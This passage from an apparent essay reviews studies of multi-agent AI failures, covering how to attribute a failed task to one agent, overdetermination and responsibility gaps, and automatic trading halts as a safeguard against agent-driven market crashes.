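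*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people but share a resource. It compared giving each person an agent with having one agent, the coordinator, serve everybody. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the separate agents usually did worse. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a limited budget for running AI jobs. Separate agents running Claude Opus 5 completed jobs worth 30% of the best possible total, even though they could message each other, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

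A shared budget can easily lead to overdetermination. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed a total of 288 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes), but the budget was 100 million. If each researcher had needed 72 million and their agents had tried to run all the jobs, three of the four would have had to cancel theirs to stay within the budget. Any three researchers' jobs would therefore form a conjunctive cause of the shortage.

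But Paliskara and colleagues also found that many agents did nothing. As the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In another setting, agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, with the facts about each patient spread over several calls. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5's agents failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the facts about their urgency by the end. If that agent could still have booked the appointment in time, its failure to do so was a but-for cause of the patient missing out.

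Using separate agents doesn't have to make results worse. With better instructions, Opus 5's agents succeeded in 95% of clinic cases, compared with 84% for the coordinator, which didn't have those instructions.

### Which agent made the task fail?

Developers increasingly use automated methods to identify which agent in a team caused a task to fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the responsible agent as the one that made the decisive error. *AgenTracer* (2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same rule and notes that several errors may qualify.

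This method is the but-for test with a rule for choosing among several but-for causes. If a task fails because of two errors that were both necessary, the earlier one gets the blame. But suppose one agent writes a faulty calculation and another independently deletes a file the program needs. Either mistake alone would make the task fail, so correcting only one doesn't help. Neither error is decisive, and by this definition no agent is responsible for the failure.

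One way to apply the modified Halpern–Pearl definition is to look for the smallest *sets* of corrections that would have saved the task. Here the only such set consists of correcting both errors. If the second agent had deleted the file only because of the faulty calculation, correcting the calculation would have been enough. So the search has to let later steps change in response to earlier corrections.

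Chance makes it harder to tell which step caused a failure. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings without changing anything, and 45.5% of Opus 5's reruns succeeded. So if a developer corrects one step and the task then succeeds, the correction may not be the reason. To find out, she would need to compare many corrected runs with many unchanged ones.

### Does redundancy leave a responsibility gap?

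Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, distinguish two meanings of "responsibility gap". In the first, whoever acted isn't the kind of agent we can hold responsible, which many people think is true of AI systems. In the second, the way a group makes decisions leaves no single member responsible for the outcome. The trading crash may involve both gaps, but overdetermination contributes only to the second, and would do so even if all the traders were people.

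The argument for a responsibility gap starts from the principle that someone is responsible for an outcome only if she could have prevented it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov 2025) applies this principle to two factories that each have 20 kilograms of pollutant, when 15 is enough to kill the fish in a river. If the factories decide at the same moment, neither can guarantee that the fish survive. So if both dump and the fish die, neither is responsible under this principle. Likewise, none of the nine trading agents could have guaranteed that there would be no crash.

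Requiring a guarantee is too strict. If only one factory dumps its pollutant, its pollution is a but-for cause of the fish dying, yet the factory isn't responsible under this definition because the other one might have killed them. The but-for test would make a lone polluter responsible, but would still excuse both factories if both pollute.

Jiang and Naumov try to close the gap by letting the factories decide in turn. If A has already dumped its pollutant, B can no longer save the fish. If A had held back, B could have saved them, and so would have been responsible for their deaths if it dumped its own pollutant. A is therefore responsible for nobody being responsible, which they call second-order responsibility. They prove that when n agents each act once in turn, someone is always responsible for a bad outcome at some order up to n.

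This approach always finds somebody responsible, but not necessarily everybody we would expect. When both factories pollute, A has second-order responsibility and B has none, although each dumped a fatal amount. For trading agents, responsibility would depend on whose order arrived first, and the orders may be only microseconds apart.

A better reply is that redundancy doesn't leave a causal gap. When the nine agents act independently, the NESS test and all three Halpern–Pearl definitions link each of them, but not the agent that didn't sell, to the crash. Baier and colleagues likewise first identify the groups that could have prevented an outcome, then divide responsibility among their members. Courts already hold people liable for overdetermined harms, though they disagree about how to divide the cost. On this view, we know who contributed to the crash and only have to settle how much each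 should pay.

The reply works well for independent agents, but copying and shared models complicate it. To say who belongs to a cause, we need to know what each agent was responding to, and that evidence may not exist. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* recorded coordination between firms in a live market. Even when the causes are clear, we have to decide what each firm and developer should have foreseen.

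The reply also doesn't help much with prevention, because none of the nine firms could have stopped the crash by changing its own agent. Mohsen and Naumov suggest designing systems so that at least two agents could prevent each harmful outcome, which lets one make up for the other's mistake. In the trading example, an exchange able to pause trading after three sales could have prevented the crash on its own. If it didn't, its failure to pause trading was a but-for cause of the crash, even though none of the sales was.

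Such a control has to react in time. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts and strict loss limits that worked without waiting for the language model prevented the crashes.
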